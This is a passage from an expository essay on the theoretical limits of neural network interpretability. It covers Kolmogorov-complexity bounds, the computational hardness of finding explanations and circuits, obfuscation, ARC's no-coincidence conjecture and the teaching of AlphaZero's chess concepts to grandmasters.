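Suzuki and Wang call the result a "quadrilemma" because it is impossible to have a difficult task, a good model, an explanation that people can understand and complete faithfulness all at once. They advise researchers and regulators to give up complete faithfulness in most applications and to explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter. The bound also applies to explanations of the model's internal steps, because we can treat the internal values as part of the output and apply the theorem again.

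The complexity of the true probabilities in the world would be a poor measure of difficulty, because they may contain endless detail that hardly ever matters, and a simple model that ignores this detail can predict almost as well. Pure chance does not make an explanation longer either. It takes about 1,000 bits to specify the results of 1,000 coin tosses, but the best model gives any particular sequence a probability of 2^−1,000, which also corresponds to 1,000 bits. The two figures cancel out, and one line is enough to explain the model. The bound requires a long explanation only if the right outputs are irregular and the model still predicts them well.

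### How long the explanation has to be

For the bank's model, the theorem sets no meaningful minimum on the length of an explanation. One short program prints "lend" and another prints "refuse", so C(y|x) is never more than a small constant. In general, specifying an output takes hardly more bits than writing it out. If a language model replies with one page of text, the theorem never requires an explanation of its probabilities for that reply to be longer than about a page. Suzuki and Wang note that an explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as the longest explanation for a single input, up to a constant, but this minimum can still be tiny compared with a file of billions of parameters.

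The bound becomes stronger if we treat many questions as a single input. Suppose a model can reliably recall the telephone numbers of a million people, each with seven random digits. One number takes about 23 bits, which is negligible next to the constant in the bound. All million take about 23 million bits, so an exact explanation of the model has to be about that long.

Nobody knows how large these figures are for real tasks. Suzuki and Wang accept that there is little hope of calculating the difficulty of an environment in practice. They hypothesize that no short program can produce good text, and cite as evidence that nobody had much success at generating text before large language models. This evidence is weak, because a short program might exist but be hard to find. A better reason to think that the bound matters for language models is that they store facts such as thousands of people's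 dates of birth.

### The function can be much simpler than the file

An engineer could fill a network with a billion weights from a standard random-number generator and leave it untrained. At 16 bits per weight, the file would take up 16 billion bits. But the generator always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, or seed, so a program about a page long can recreate the whole network, and K(f) is at most the length of that program. An exact explanation can therefore be far shorter than the model without violating either theorem.

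A network can also have a short description because of how it was trained. Suppose the bank trains a model on 5,000 completed forms. Each form takes 20 bits for the answers and one for the correct decision, for a total of 105,000 bits. If training is deterministic, these examples, the training program and the seed determine every weight, so K(f) is at most 105,000 bits plus the length of the program and the seed. The examples take about a tenth as many bits as the full table, however many parameters the network has.

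No training method could have learned the coin-toss table from those 5,000 forms. The resulting model would have been right about half the time on forms it had not seen. So if a network does well on new cases, it has learned regularities that a typical function lacks, and the 53 per cent figure does not apply to it.

Rao's calculation for smooth functions is less encouraging. The output of such a function changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input (this L is unrelated to the one in the previous theorem). We can describe the function to within an error δ by dividing the space of inputs into boxes and recording one value for each. The number of boxes grows roughly as (L/δ)ᵈ, where d is the number of inputs. With ten divisions per input, three inputs need 1,000 boxes and 20 inputs need 10²⁰.

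This is less serious than it looks, for two reasons. First, Rao points out that real data often lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. If data with 1,000 dimensions lie close to a surface with ten, the exponent is ten rather than 1,000. Second, a list of boxes is often a wasteful way to describe a function. For example, the sum of 20 numbers is a smooth function that we can describe exactly in a few words.

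A trained network may contain some material that can be described briefly and some that cannot. A language model has presumably learned grammatical patterns that take much less space to state than the sentences they cover. It has also stored facts that do not follow from any rule, and an exact description has to list these one by one.

### Nobody can show that a large model has reached the limit

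An engineer who finds a program that computes f and is a tenth as long as the parameter file has shown that K(f) is at most that length. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence (2025)* states that people can always establish an upper limit on complexity by producing a program, but cannot in general certify that it is the shortest. They can't settle the question by running every shorter program to see whether one computes f, because some of those programs never stop and there is no general way to tell which.

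No sound, fairly short procedure can prove that a particular string needs more than a billion bits to describe. If one could, a short program could go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that succeeds and print the string it is about. That program would itself describe the string in far fewer than a billion bits, contradicting the proof. *A New Approach to Formal Language Theory by Kolmogorov Complexity* concludes that the overwhelming majority of strings are incompressible, but that people can prove this for only finitely many of them.

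An optimist could therefore settle an argument about a particular large model by producing a short exact description of it, but a pessimist can only point out that nobody has found one yet.

### Long and clear, short and baffling

Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for understanding. They estimate that someone who read English day and night would read about four billion bits a year. People can memorize far less. The record for reciting the digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits, which is less than a quarter of the size of the table for the bank's 20 questions.

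They go further and claim that an excessively long explanation is uninterpretable whatever it contains. They answer the objection that a long text may be very regular by arguing that a regular text always has a short equivalent. For example, a text that repeats "01" a million times can be replaced by the short instruction to write "01" a million times.

The telephone directory is a harder case for Suzuki and Wang, because any exact description of it has to contain all of its million random numbers, and nobody can hold that many in mind. Yet finding a number takes only one line. They are right that length prevents understanding if understanding a model means being able to recall everything it would do, but length alone does not prevent it if understanding means being able to see how any given answer comes about.

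The opposite case is a network that learns a board game only by playing against itself. The rules, the training program and the random seed determine all its weights, if the computers do the calculations in the same order each time. The rules, program and seed might fill a few dozen pages, even if the network has a billion weights. By Suzuki and Wang's definition, those pages are a completely faithful explanation, since a fixed program could use them to repeat the training and then calculate the probability of every move. But a player would not learn from them why the network gave up a strong piece on move 20.

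The board-game network is evidence against Rao's claim that Kolmogorov complexity corresponds to the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand a function's behaviour. The network's behaviour has a short description, but computing a single move from that description might take weeks, and the result still wouldn't explain the move.

### Which models this makes opaque

Someone who says that a model cannot be made transparent may mean that no explanation of it is short enough to read. The counting argument proves that some functions have no explanation that short. With 40 yes-or-no questions instead of 20, the table has about 1.1 trillion bits, and almost no function has a much shorter exact description. Reading a description of that length would take about 270 years without sleep, and reading an explanation that was wrong a tenth of the time would still take about 145 years.

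But a network could acquire such a function only by storing more or less the whole table, so these are not the models that people worry about. Among trained models, the argument applies to those that have stored more unrelated facts than anyone could read, which may well include some large language models. An exact account of everything such a model would do would be too long for anyone to read. So would an exact account of its internal steps, since that would also determine all its outputs.

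The argument does not rule out an accurate explanation of one decision, however large the model. It also leaves room for a short account of how the model works in general, with the stored facts kept in a separate list for people to consult. Whether a particular network's general workings can be separated from its stored facts in this way depends on what it has learned. Even if a short account exists, finding it may take more computation than is practical.

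## How much computation it takes to find or check an explanation

Computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by how fast the work grows with the problem's size. Suppose we want to seat n wedding guests at three tables so that nobody sits with an enemy. We can check a seating plan quickly by going through the pairs of enemies once, but finding a plan that works may take much longer, because there are 3ⁿ possible plans. NP is the class of problems whose solutions we can check quickly. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as n² or n³. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give us a quick method for every problem in NP. The seating problem is NP-complete, which means it is both NP-hard and in NP. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe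 none exists, though nobody has proved it.

### The smallest reason for a decision

Suppose the bank's form records only whether the applicant has a job, a home, savings and a guarantor. The model approves a loan for anyone who has a job and either a home or both savings and a guarantor. One applicant has all four and gets the loan.

A sufficient reason is a set of answers that settles the decision whatever the other answers are. "Job and home" is one, since the bank would lend with or without the savings and the guarantor. "Job, savings and guarantor" is another. We can't leave an answer out of either, but "job and home" is shorter, and no single answer is enough. It is therefore the minimal sufficient reason, meaning the smallest part of the input that fixes the output. (Some writers also call the longer reason minimal, because it contains nothing superfluous.)

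We can try all 16 sets of answers to four questions, but 300 questions have more possible sets of answers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Checking even one set may mean going through an enormous number of forms.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard it is to find small sufficient reasons in different kinds of model. They also studied three related problems: checking whether a given set of answers is a sufficient reason, finding the fewest changes that would reverse the decision, and counting how many forms lead to a loan when some answers are fixed. For our applicant, one change is enough to reverse the decision, because they would be refused without the job. If we fix only "yes" for the job, five of the eight possible forms lead to a loan.

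The decision diagrams are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions in which no question appears twice on the same path. Decision trees are a special case. The linear classifiers add up weighted inputs and compare the sum with a threshold. The multilayer networks use the same kind of neuron as the loan network.

| Problem | Decision diagram | Linear classifier | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can k changes or fewer reverse the decision? | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
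| Is this set a sufficient reason? | Quick | Quick | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with k answers or fewer? | NP-complete | Quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many forms lead to a loan? | Quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is as hard as showing that an NP-complete problem has no solution. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably stay hard even for someone who could solve every problem in NP instantly. #P-complete problems are as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-complete problem.

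Linear classifiers are easy to explain because we can rank the inputs by how strongly each pushes towards the decision. If the top k inputs are not a sufficient reason for the decision, no other k inputs are. Neural networks are hard to explain because their neurons can imitate logic gates: max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x", and max(0, x + y − 1) computes "x and y". People can therefore build any logic puzzle into a network, so a method that could explain every network quickly could also solve every puzzle quickly.

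These results mostly agree with the common view that networks are harder to interpret than simpler models, but finding the smallest reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which many people consider the most readable models. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational complexity is the right measure of interpretability, and the comparison between trees and linear classifiers depends on the problem chosen.

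For accuracy, checking a reason matters more than finding the shortest one. "You got the loan because you have a job and a home" can be true even if a shorter reason exists, but only if you would have got the loan however you had filled in the rest of the form. A single exception refutes it, and for a neural network there may be no quick way to show that no exceptions exist.

A test set can't show how many parts of the input a classifier needs. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied a digit classifier with 16 input blocks, each taking one of four values. On 510 test inputs, 11 of the blocks were enough to determine every prediction, but on all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs, 15 were needed. Simas could establish this without running every input because the classifier was a decision tree, whose branches sort the inputs into groups with one prediction each. For a compact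 circuit without such visible structure, checking whether even one input variable is unnecessary is coNP-complete.

### Searching inside the network

Barceló and colleagues looked for explanations in terms of inputs. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) looked for explanations in terms of circuits in multilayer networks. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are off. For the applicant the loan network refused, h₂ alone gives a score of −2.5, so it is sufficient for the refusal. The score is 2.5 with h₁ alone and 0.5 with neither, so the bank would lend in both cases.

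That circuit is local, because it only has to work for one applicant. Deciding whether a network has a local sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete, though we can check a candidate by running it once. The global version, in which the circuit has to agree with the network on every possible input, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Several other searches that interpretability researchers carry out are NP-hard too:

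- Ablation: find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output.
- Clamping: find a small set that changes the output when we fix its activations at a chosen value.
- Patching: find a small set whose activations, copied from one run into others, bring that run's output with them.
- Necessity: find a small set that overlaps with every sufficient circuit.

Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a small sufficient circuit remains intractable, under standard assumptions, even if the network has few layers, few inputs and small weights and the circuit itself is small. Limiting features like these makes some hard problems manageable, but it doesn't help much with this one.

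Finding a sufficient circuit close in size to the smallest is also hard. No quick method can guarantee one within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within as small a percentage of its size as we like. The same limits apply to methods that may occasionally fail or occasionally run for a long time.

Some useful searches are tractable. Researchers can quickly find neurons that respond strongly to every example in one set and weakly to every example in another, since they only have to run the examples and check each neuron's response. They can also take a short list of candidate neurons and test whether removing any few of them would change the output.

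The most interesting tractable case is what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which gives the right output and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. Suppose the output is right with all the network's neurons on and wrong with all of them off. To find a quasi-minimal circuit, we put the neurons in a row and switch off the first half. If the output is still right, we switch off more, and if it is wrong, we switch some back on. By halving the range each time, we need only about 20 tests in a network with a million neurons to find a point where switching off one more neuron makes the output wrong. The neurons still on at that point are the circuit. We know that one of them is necessary, but any of the others could be superfluous.

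A popular automatic method for finding circuits goes through a model's components one at a time and removes each one whose removal has little effect on behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues point out that this method runs in polynomial time, so it shouldn't be expected to find the smallest circuits, though it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. They think this helps explain why its circuits often contain components that do nothing or fail on new inputs.

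### What worst-case results leave open

All these results apply to methods that must work on every network, including one built around a logic puzzle. They don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have internal structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far is against this, because current methods often find unfaithful circuits. This evidence is weak, since a crude method can fail on an easy problem.

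Even NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice. Researchers can efficiently translate the search for a local sufficient circuit into a satisfiability problem, the task of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables in a logical formula makes it true. Programs that do this work reasonably well on many practical cases. The global search probably has no such efficient translation.

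Another option is to build models whose structure makes the search easy. In a neural additive model, each input goes through its own small network, and the model adds up the results. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to rank the inputs much as one would for a linear classifier. After some preparation, its method can find a smallest sufficient reason with a number of proofs that grows logarithmically with the number of inputs, while for ordinary networks that number can grow exponentially. But like a readable rule, an additive model would replace an opaque network instead of explaining it, and it could not reproduce the loan network's scores, because the effect of job tenure in that network depends on income and debt.

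### What a guarantee costs

For networks that already exist, researchers can settle for a circuit that may not be the smallest and that has to agree with the network only near certain inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for image classifiers. For each example image, they define a region containing every image that differs from it by no more than a set amount. They give the circuit and the whole network the same image and use a verifier (a program that proves statements about networks) to show that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for every image in the region. They start from the whole network and try removing one component at a time, leaving it out if the proof succeeds.

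They compared this with the usual approach, which tests each removal only on sample images. The components were single neurons for the digits and convolutional filters (groups of neurons that detect one pattern across an image) for the rest. All the certified circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

| Images | Time per circuit, usual method | Average components, usual method | Usual circuits that held throughout the region | Time per circuit, certified | Average components, certified |
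|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.23 seconds | 16.5 | 46.5% | 50 minutes | 19.2 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.31 seconds | 12.6 | 19.2% | 10 minutes | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.11 seconds | 28.9 | 27.6% | 17 minutes | 29.6 |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 0.01 seconds | 5.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes | 6.8 |

So the certified circuits were only slightly larger, but they took thousands of times longer to find.

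Researchers usually test a circuit by setting all other components to zero or to their average values, which is somewhat arbitrary. Hadad and colleagues also offer a stronger guarantee, that the circuit gives nearly the right output whatever values the other components could take for any image in the region. Certifying this took up to 90 minutes per circuit. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with zeros or averages met the same standard.

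A search that removes one component at a time can also stop too early. Suppose a circuit has three components and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. One component copies the input x₂, and the other two both copy x₁. The copies of x₁ cancel out, so the output is always x₂. We could remove both copies of x₁ without changing the output, but removing any single component makes it wrong, so the search keeps all three. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if a circuit has to meet both guarantees at once and certain technical conditions hold. Adding components to a faithful circuit then never makes it unfaithful, so the search ends with a circuit that becomes unfaithful if we remove any set of components, although a different circuit might still be smaller.

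The networks were standard test cases for verifiers and were far smaller than current language models. Hadad and colleagues say verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models. The guarantees also don't cover what a circuit's components compute, so the problem of rival interpretations remains.

### Undecidable programs and unpredictable processes

Two well-known ideas about computation seem to give the pessimist a stronger argument than NP-hardness, but neither does.

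In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. The difficulty comes from programs that may run forever. If a procedure could always tell whether a program ever prints "7", we could use it to tell whether any other program stops, by adding an instruction to print "7" at the end of that program. Alan Turing had already shown that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it stops.

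But a network of fixed size always stops, because each neuron does its calculation once. With the 20-question form, the bank could answer any question about who gets a loan by running its model on all 1,048,576 forms. The same method can decide all the problems that Barceló and colleagues studied. Even when the inputs can be any real numbers, verifiers can settle many questions exactly for networks with neurons like those in the loan network. Checking every input can take far too much computation, since there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, but Rice's theorem doesn't add to that difficulty. The theorem could apply to a larger system in which a model reads from and writes to an unlimited memory, but a model-specific explanation is only about the network.

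The other idea is Stephen Wolfram's. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find out its result with much less work than running it step by step. One of his examples, Rule 30, starts with a row of white cells and one black cell. To colour a cell in the next row, look at the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. The new cell is black in two cases:

- The left neighbour is black, and the other two cells are white.
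- The left neighbour is white, and at least one of the other two is black.

The middle of the resulting pattern looks random, and nobody knows a shortcut for finding the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row.

Yet we know exactly how every cell gets its colour. We can even explain some of the pattern without running the process. The black edge on the left moves outwards by one cell in every row, because a white cell with a white neighbour on its left and a black one on its right always turns black. So a process can be irreducible for some questions but easy to explain for others.

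Predicting a trained network's output is easy, because anyone with the weights can run it. Even if there were no quicker way to get that output, we could still find out what h₂ responds to. Irreducibility is more of a problem for someone who wants to know what training will produce before it happens. Greif wanted to reserve the term "essential opacity" for problems where people have to compute every step. Even then, they lack a shortcut to the result, which is different from lacking an explanation.

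### Code that no efficient reader can understand

Cryptography offers the clearest case of opacity in principle. An obfuscator is a program that rewrites other programs so that they do the same thing but are hard to read. An indistinguishability obfuscator O has to meet two conditions:

- For every program C, the rewritten program O(C) computes the same function as C and is at most polynomially larger.
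- If C₁ and C₂ are equally long and compute the same function, no polynomial-time reader can tell O(C₁) from O(C₂) noticeably better than by guessing.

*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020) bases such an obfuscator on standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

Suppose we add idle steps to the two algorithms for exclusive-or, either-not-both and one-without-the-other, until they are equally long. We then obfuscate one of them and give a researcher all of the resulting code. If a quick method for finding circuits detected "a or b" in the code when it came from either-not-both, but not when it came from one-without-the-other, the researcher could use that method to tell the two apart, which would contradict the second condition. Every quick method must therefore give the same results about equally often in both cases, so none can reliably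 identify which steps the original program used.

The researcher can read every line, run the code on any input and change any internal value. The function is as simple as a function can be. So secrecy, scale and the limits of human memory don't cause this opacity, and a computer that read the code would do no better than the researcher.

It is fair to treat the rewritten code as a new program with its own steps, and where it came from as a question about history. The researcher can trace those steps one by one, but the trace would be a long list of tiny operations, no more helpful than a printout of a network's weights. No reader can efficiently recover the short description that would make sense of them.

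The result depends on unproven assumptions, and the obfuscation hides only the differences between programs that compute the same function. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can hide everything except the inputs and outputs of every program, although obfuscation is sometimes described that way. The opacity also depends on the reader, because whoever ran the obfuscator and kept the original program can explain the code to anyone.

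Researchers have also proved related results about hidden behaviour in trained models.

### Does ordinary training obfuscate?

An obfuscator is a delicate construction that took cryptographers years to find, and its existence doesn't show that ordinary training does anything similar. There is no obvious reason why training would make the steps between input and output hard to read, but there is also no reason why it would make them easy to read.

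The Alignment Research Center looks for mathematical ways to understand neural networks. Its *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes how a model could contain two quite different mechanisms that nobody can feasibly tell apart, and gives some reasons to think this is possible in theory. It adds that a pathological example might interest only theorists.

A more recent essay, the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, concedes that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone could obfuscate them. Its author, who speaks only for himself, proposes watching training instead and recording each new structure as it appears in the weights. An engineer who did this would be in a similar position to someone who had watched the weights being obfuscated.

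The same essay discusses AlphaZero, a real self-taught board-game network whose weights are determined by a short program and a random seed. The program takes up a few pages but explains nothing in practice, while the network has a billion weights but runs in a moment. The essay suggests that a useful description might be a series of programs between these two, each longer than the last but faster to run. The author calls many of these ideas half-baked.

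### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Center's researchers expect explanations to exist because of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, most mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimals of π, although nobody has proved it. If the digit 3 turned out to make up 11 per cent, they would expect to find an explanation.

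Jacob Hilton explains that the principle doesn't cover every surprise. Ten bits can pick out about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance, and those need no further explanation.

In 2025 Eric Neyman turned the principle into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It is about reversible circuits, which are circuits of logic gates that never lose information, so that one can always work out the input from the output. (These are complete programs, unlike the circuits that researchers look for inside networks.) Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and let P(C) be the following property:

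No input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros.

For n = 10, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. If C scrambled its inputs at random, each of them would have a chance of 1 in 1,024 of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect this to happen about 1,024 times. The probability that it never happens is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. In general it is

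(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

Some circuits have property P anyway. For example, one circuit flips every bit, so an input ending in zeros always gives an output ending in ones, which fully explains why P holds for that circuit.

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which takes a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every C with the property P, some advice π of polynomial length makes V accept;
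- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

Here π is the explanation, and V is the procedure for checking it. Without the second condition, V could accept everything.

The 99 per cent matters because if V had to reject every circuit without the property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Given any logic puzzle, we can build a reversible circuit that has P exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so deciding whether P holds is coNP-hard. The stricter conjecture would then mean that every unsolvable puzzle has a short proof that it is unsolvable, which most computer scientists think is false. The weaker version allows V some mistakes, so an explanation in this sense is strong evidence rather than proof. For example, if a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the rest, the chance that it has P is about 37 per cent.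 V should accept this structure as an explanation, even though many such circuits lack P.

Neural networks motivate the conjecture. A trained network makes far fewer errors than one with random weights, which would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing in its structure explained the difference. The Alignment Research Center says that if the conjecture were false, it might lose faith that networks are explainable in the sense it uses.

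Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Neyman suspects that if it is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. He also says the wording may need to change. The evidence for the conjecture is modest. Neyman reports that when the Center generated small circuits with the property in one particular way, the reason they had it was immediately obvious. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a weak version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions.

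The Alignment Research Center has since turned to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The Center has a method that estimates the average output of multilayer networks from their weights more efficiently than running them on random inputs, at least on average over random weights. Trained networks are harder because they contain learned structure. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that, when it comes to finding and using such structure, there is not yet "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure would be a bad sign.

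The conjecture is consistent with the results on obfuscation, because it implies only that a checkable explanation exists, not that anyone can find it in a reasonable time. For an obfuscated circuit, the advice could consist of the original circuit, an explanation of that circuit, and the obfuscator's random choices. The verifier could then repeat the obfuscation and check that it produces the same obfuscated circuit, although nobody could recover the advice from that circuit alone.

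The conjecture also doesn't require that a person could understand the advice. The Center wants explanations that a computer can use, for example to estimate how often a model will fail badly, and it doesn't think it is safe to assume that the structures needed for this will make sense to people.

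## Whether models use concepts that people cannot learn

A neuron in a large loan network might respond to a pattern among borrowers for which people have no concept. The pessimist thinks such cases could make a network permanently opaque, because people can understand an explanation only if they have or can learn the concepts it uses. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors, whether or not people can follow the result, so a network may end up computing with concepts that people neither have nor can learn. People could not understand a correct description of such a network, even a short one.

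### Lacking a concept and being unable to learn it

Unfamiliar concepts make a model opaque in principle only if people could never learn some of them, just as a cat could never learn what a prime number is. A concept that nobody has yet may still be learnable. Nobody had the concept of magnetic lines of force before Michael Faraday, and physicists needed about two decades to develop it fully, but teachers now explain it to children with a magnet and some iron filings.

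Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish alien concepts from machine concepts that people don't yet understand but may come to understand through effort, translation or a good explanation. Alien concepts affect the model's computation, but people cannot come to understand them or effectively translate them into human terms.

Every neuron has an exact definition in terms of the input, so it is not obvious that a network could contain an alien concept. The definition of h₂ in the small loan network takes one line. A neuron deep inside a large network might need millions of terms, but each step would still be ordinary arithmetic. An alien concept would therefore have a translation, but one too long for anyone to follow. An explanation that is short in the network's terms could become enormously long in ours.

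People learn many concepts that they cannot define. Most of us learned to recognise sarcasm from examples. A network's concept is therefore beyond us only if its definition is too long to follow and we cannot learn it from examples either. Researchers can at least test whether people can learn it from examples.

### The principle of explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful view the principle of explanatory optimism, and give a strong and a weak version of it. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge and belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". The weak version is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such an intelligence. Both versions assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations, memory devices and other tools.

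Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak principle is true. But they present both versions of the principle as conjectures and say that they don't argue for them. They also leave others to define the complexity class, although the principle's meaning depends almost entirely on it. The principle is true by definition if the class contains only the intelligences that people can understand, but if the class contains every network that anyone might train, the principle is just the claim that the pessimist denies.

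The physicist David Deutsch draws an analogy with computation. Alan Turing showed that a single machine, with the right program and enough memory, can compute whatever any other machine can. A person with enough paper and time can do the same. Perhaps explanation has a similar threshold, and any mind above it can understand whatever any other such mind understands.

The analogy may fail because carrying out a computation is not the same as understanding it. In a thought experiment from 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers satisfy Chinese speakers, but the person doesn't understand what the answers mean. Some philosophers reply that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Even if they are right, this would not help the bank's engineer, who wants to understand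 the network personally, not just be part of a system that understands it.

Computational universality also assumes unlimited time and memory. Paper can store a million intermediate results, but to understand how they are related, a reader has to hold some of them in mind at once. So the analogy suggests that people could carry out any computation a network does, but it gives little reason to think they could always find a concept that makes sense of it.

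### How a network computes and what it has learned

A network can be opaque in two ways that are easy to confuse. People may not know how it computes its outputs and changes during training, or they may not know which features of the data it has learned to rely on.

Researchers can study how a network processes information separately from what that information represents. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured how much information each layer of a network carried about the input and the correct output during training. The layers first gained information about the output, then lost information about the input, though later work found that this pattern depends heavily on the activation function. The data were points on a sphere, and what the points stood for made no difference to the measurements.

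A year later, the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek took the opposite approach. Their networks had to detect signs of a hypothetical new particle. They removed information about physical quantities from the data, one quantity at a time, and checked how much performance fell. In one version of the task, removing the information about the particle's mass left the network unable to detect it. In another, the network still did better than guessing until they also removed the information about a quantity related to the angles at which particles emerge. The physicists could therefore tell what the networks had relied on without following their internal steps.

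They could do this because they already had the concept of mass. If a network relied on a quantity that nobody had thought of, nobody would know what to remove. Engineers might produce an explanation whose steps all matched the model's own, but it could end with "feature 4,017 was active" without anyone knowing what that feature represented. People could therefore understand how a network computes and still not understand what it has learned.

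The risk that a model uses concepts people cannot learn is greatest when it finds patterns without human-supplied labels in a field where the existing theory is incomplete. Labels such as "signal" and "background" express concepts that physicists already have. If a network instead finds an unlabelled cluster of strange events, physicists might need a new theory to describe what the events have in common, as they once needed quantum theory to make sense of atoms. But they did find quantum theory, so this history is better evidence that discoveries can come before the concepts needed to describe them than that some concepts are unlearnable.

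### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The most direct test so far comes from chess, where the self-taught AlphaZero became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

They searched for the concepts in four stages:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version would be expected to score about 68 per cent against the other, so these positions probably called for ideas that AlphaZero had learned late.
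2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that separated them.
3. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They trained it on positions that exemplified a concept, and tested whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions.
4. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games.

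In the second stage, the direction v was the one with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, respectively. For ideas about avoiding something, the inequality reverses.

The third stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the fourth eliminated 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000.

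The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. Then they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
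|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The four players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and the puzzles may have differed in difficulty. All four studied concept puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general. (Schut and colleagues checked for this with the student network and found that it learned less from random positions from AlphaZero's games.) But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

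One player solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the puzzles given before the lesson, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop and retreats it on the next move. The opponent chases the bishop away by moving a pawn, which weakens the king's position, and in one continuation this weakness justifies giving up a queen for a knight and a bishop. Every part of the plan is familiar to a strong player, but the combination goes against the usual principles. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people partly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. If so, the grandmasters were mostly learning new uses for concepts they already had, which is easier than learning something entirely new.

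Another lesson, about playing for space with fewer pieces or pawns than the opponent, failed. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a different puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues say the concept may be inherently difficult and need more examples to learn.

A player who answers correctly may still not have AlphaZero's concept. A grandmaster might have formed a different idea that leads to the same moves, just as the rules "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" give the same outputs.

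### The concepts that nobody tried to teach

The student was the latest version of AlphaZero whose moves matched the final version's less than a fifth of the time. A concept could have dropped out because the student could not learn it or because the student had already learned it. The 97.6 per cent is therefore not the share of AlphaZero's concepts that people cannot learn.

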